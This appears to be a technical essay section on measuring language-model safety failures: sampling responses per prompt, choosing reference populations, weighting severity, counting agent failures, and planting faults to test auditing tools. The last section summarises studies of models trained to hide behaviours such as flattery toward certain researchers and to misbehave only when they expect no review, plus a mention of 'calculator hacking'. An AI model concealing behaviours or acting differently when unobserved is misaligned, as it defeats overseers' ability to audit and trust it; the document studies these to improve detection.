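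A group's average failure rate is less sensitive to the number of responses per prompt than the count of prompts that ever failed, but the average does not show how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose every prompt in one group of 100 fails 2% of the time, while in another group of 100, two prompts always fail and the rest never do. Both groups average 2%. With one response per prompt, a team would see about two failing prompts in each group. With 50 responses per prompt, it would see about 64 in the first group and still only two in the second. The first group may have a shared weakness, while the two failing prompts in the second need separate explanations.

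The spread also determines whether to collect more responses or more prompts. With $m$ randomly chosen prompts and $n$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated group rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mn} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the failure rates $p_i$ between prompts and $w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Extra responses reduce only the second term. In the group with two bad prompts, $w$ is zero, so repeating the prompts adds nothing, and only new prompts would make the estimate more precise.

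A slice discovery method should treat each prompt as one item and use the prompt's failure rate as the loss. If it treated every response as a separate item but embedded only the prompts, 50 responses to one prompt would have the same embedding and look like a perfectly coherent slice.

The number of responses needed per prompt depends on what is being measured. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small models. A judge labeled each response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time, a majority of three matched it 95.1% of the time, and a majority of ten 97.8%. This suggests that a few responses are enough to establish what a model usually does. Finding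 rare failures takes many more, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in 20 still has "refusal" as its most common label.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that more prompts produced an unsafe response after collecting more responses or raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Reports of a failure rate should therefore state the temperature. Some of the variation comes from the judge. In Larsen's study, it gave mixed labels to identical responses for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts.

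The AIRBench study also offers some support for slice discovery, because chat model failures seem to cluster in an embedding to some extent. Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts that had not failed in five tries and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to those of prompts that had failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth. The comparison excluded prompts with the same intent, so near copies don't explain the result. However, many of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

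### Worse than which average?

A slice is an error slice only in comparison with a reference population, and for prompts, the reference depends on who collected them. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 8% of dangerous requests disguised as fiction. These invented averages show how different the group can look:

| Reference population | Average failure rate | The fiction group looks |
|---|---|---|
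| Ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 80 times worse |
| Red-team prompts | 8% | Average |
| Harder red-team prompts | 20% | Better than average |

Testers write red-team prompts to cause failures, so a high average failure rate is a sign that they succeeded. Someone who searched only the red-team set would not find the fiction group. Even against ordinary traffic, the gap is 7.9 percentage points, less than the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for images. A ratio of failure rates is more informative when failures are rare, but it can make a trivial problem look serious, so it is best to report both failure rates.

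OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes tests on difficult conversations from real use and warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. It also forecasts failure rates in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, such as 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 responses.

The forecasts use a method from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove a response and have the new model write its own. They used this to predict whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on the difficult prompts. Individual forecasts could still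 be badly wrong. For a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but Williams and colleagues also got useful, though weaker, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

Standard red-team sets are a poor substitute for ordinary traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. No large public collection of real attacks exists, so the comparison does not show that these benchmarks are unlike real attacks.

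The choice of prompts also affects how common each category of failure appears. In an example from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), models refused sexual requests and requests about violence or extremism at similar rates. After weighting these rates by how often users make each kind of request, the researchers estimated that exposure to sexual content was about ten times as high as exposure to violent or extremist content.

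A group's own failure rate can also change, because a description such as "requests framed as fiction" covers both a novelist's questions and a tester's disguised attacks. A new-input test might find almost no failures on prompts from novelists and many on prompts from testers. Prompts that a language model wrote to fit the description would differ from both. The result of such a test therefore means little unless the reader knows where the prompts came from.

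The right reference depends on the purpose. Ordinary traffic works for estimating how often users will encounter a failure. To find out whether the fictional framing matters, a team should compare each request with a plain version of it. If the model fails on 1% of the plain versions and 8% of the fictional ones, the framing accounts for seven percentage points.

### Direction and severity

A single failure rate mixes harmful answers with unnecessary refusals. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes on each of two groups of 1,000 prompts. In the first group, all the prompts are harmless, and it refuses 50 of them. In the second, 50 prompts are harmful, and it answers all of them. Both groups have a failure rate of 5%, even though the model failed on every harmful prompt in the second. It is clearer to calculate harmful answers as a share of the prompts the model should refuse, and unnecessary refusals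 as a share of those it should answer.

Partial answers make it less clear which responses count as failures. In Larsen's study, the judge's label changed between runs for 24.9% of prompts on average. That figure fell to 17.8% when he counted partial answers as full answers and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. This choice could determine whether a group of prompts that mostly get partial answers counts as an error slice.

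Some scoring systems give more detail than a yes or no. StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own scoring rules, calculates

$$S = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8} ,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and specific the response is, from 1 to 5. A response that scores 2 on both has $S = 0.25$. Broadwater and Broadwater counted any score above zero as a failure but also kept a stricter threshold of 0.5, which this response would not reach.

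These scores measure how fully a model complied, not how much damage the response could do. Detailed instructions for shoplifting and for making a nerve agent could both score 1. The five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation, since labelers could rate a response as harmful even if the instructions in it would not work.

Accounting for severity can reverse a ranking of prompt groups by failure rate. Suppose one group produces 50 mild failures per 100,000 conversations and another produces one grave failure in the same number. If a team considers the grave failure as bad as 1,000 mild ones, the second group is 20 times as important. That weight is a judgment no experiment can supply, so it is better to report mild and grave failures separately than to hide the judgment in a single score. Grave failures are also hard to rule out. If a team sees none in 3,000 randomly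 sampled responses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

For agents (models that act through tools), the right unit to count may be a whole sequence of actions. Reading a private file and sending an email can each be harmless, but together they can be harmful if the email sends the file to a stranger. *StepSafe* (2026) counts each unsafe sequence once and assigns its category at a single "boundary step". Rates per step and per task can differ greatly. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about 39% of 50-step tasks will contain an unsafe step.

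Evaluations of agents also need separate rates for how often an agent takes an unsafe action and how often a defense blocks a safe and useful one. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, measures both. If the defense replaces a blocked action with another, the benchmark scores the replacement, because that is what affects the network.

### Planting faults in a language model

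Researchers already train language models to have known faults, mainly to test auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviors and not admit to it. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many responses. Others depend on the context, and these can be close to a planted slice. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else.

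An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if a language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. It succeeded 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which has another model write passages for the investigated model to continue.

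These figures resemble a discovery rate for models with one true slice each. There is no false discovery rate, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Adding one would be difficult because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults Llama already had, so a "wrong" guess might describe one of them.

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviors in models trained on documents describing those behaviors, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Continuing a passage resembles training on documents, so the tool may have partly recovered the training data, and real faults may not leave such a trace.

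Models don't always learn the faults planted in them, as Plumb and colleagues found with photographs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the original Qwen model's.

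Kane and colleagues also trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then trained a small share of each model's parameters on overt examples of the bad behavior. These five models learned the behavior faster than the controls, which revealed the hidden fault. But slice discovery is supposed to identify the prompts that trigger a fault, and this method does not.

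A planted-slice test could build on both studies. Researchers would train each model to fail on several describable groups of prompts, such as legal questions written as bullet points, and keep an unmodified copy as a control. The failures would include harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. Some groups would share a topic, and others a format or tone. After checking that the model failed as intended, researchers would run it several times on a large set of ordinary prompts. They would give the slice discovery method the prompts, the responses and a judge's labels, but not the definitions of the planted groups.

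The control would let researchers calculate a false discovery rate, which Plumb and colleagues could not do for photographs. For each proposed slice, they could collect new prompts that fit its description, run both models on them and have people label the responses. If only the modified model fails unusually often, the slice reflects the planted fault or a side effect of the training. If both models do, the slice is a natural weakness. If neither does, the slice is a false discovery.

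Such a test could also measure how much judge error interferes with the search. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 prompts belong to a planted slice, and that the model fails on 20% of these and 1% of the others. With one response per prompt, a perfect judge would flag about 20 failures inside the slice and 19 outside, so about half of the flags would be in the slice. The judge from the first example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, would flag about 20 responses inside the slice and 74 outside, reducing the slice's share to 22%. Researchers could run the search once with human labels and once with judge labels to see how many slices the judge's mistakes hide, then vary the failure rate and the number of responses per prompt.

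A method that scores well on planted faults could still fail on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training changes a small, recognizable part of a model's internal representations, which may make planted faults easier to find. A slice discovery method that uses only prompts and responses could not use this change directly, but planted failures would still be easier for it to find if they resembled one another more than natural failures do.
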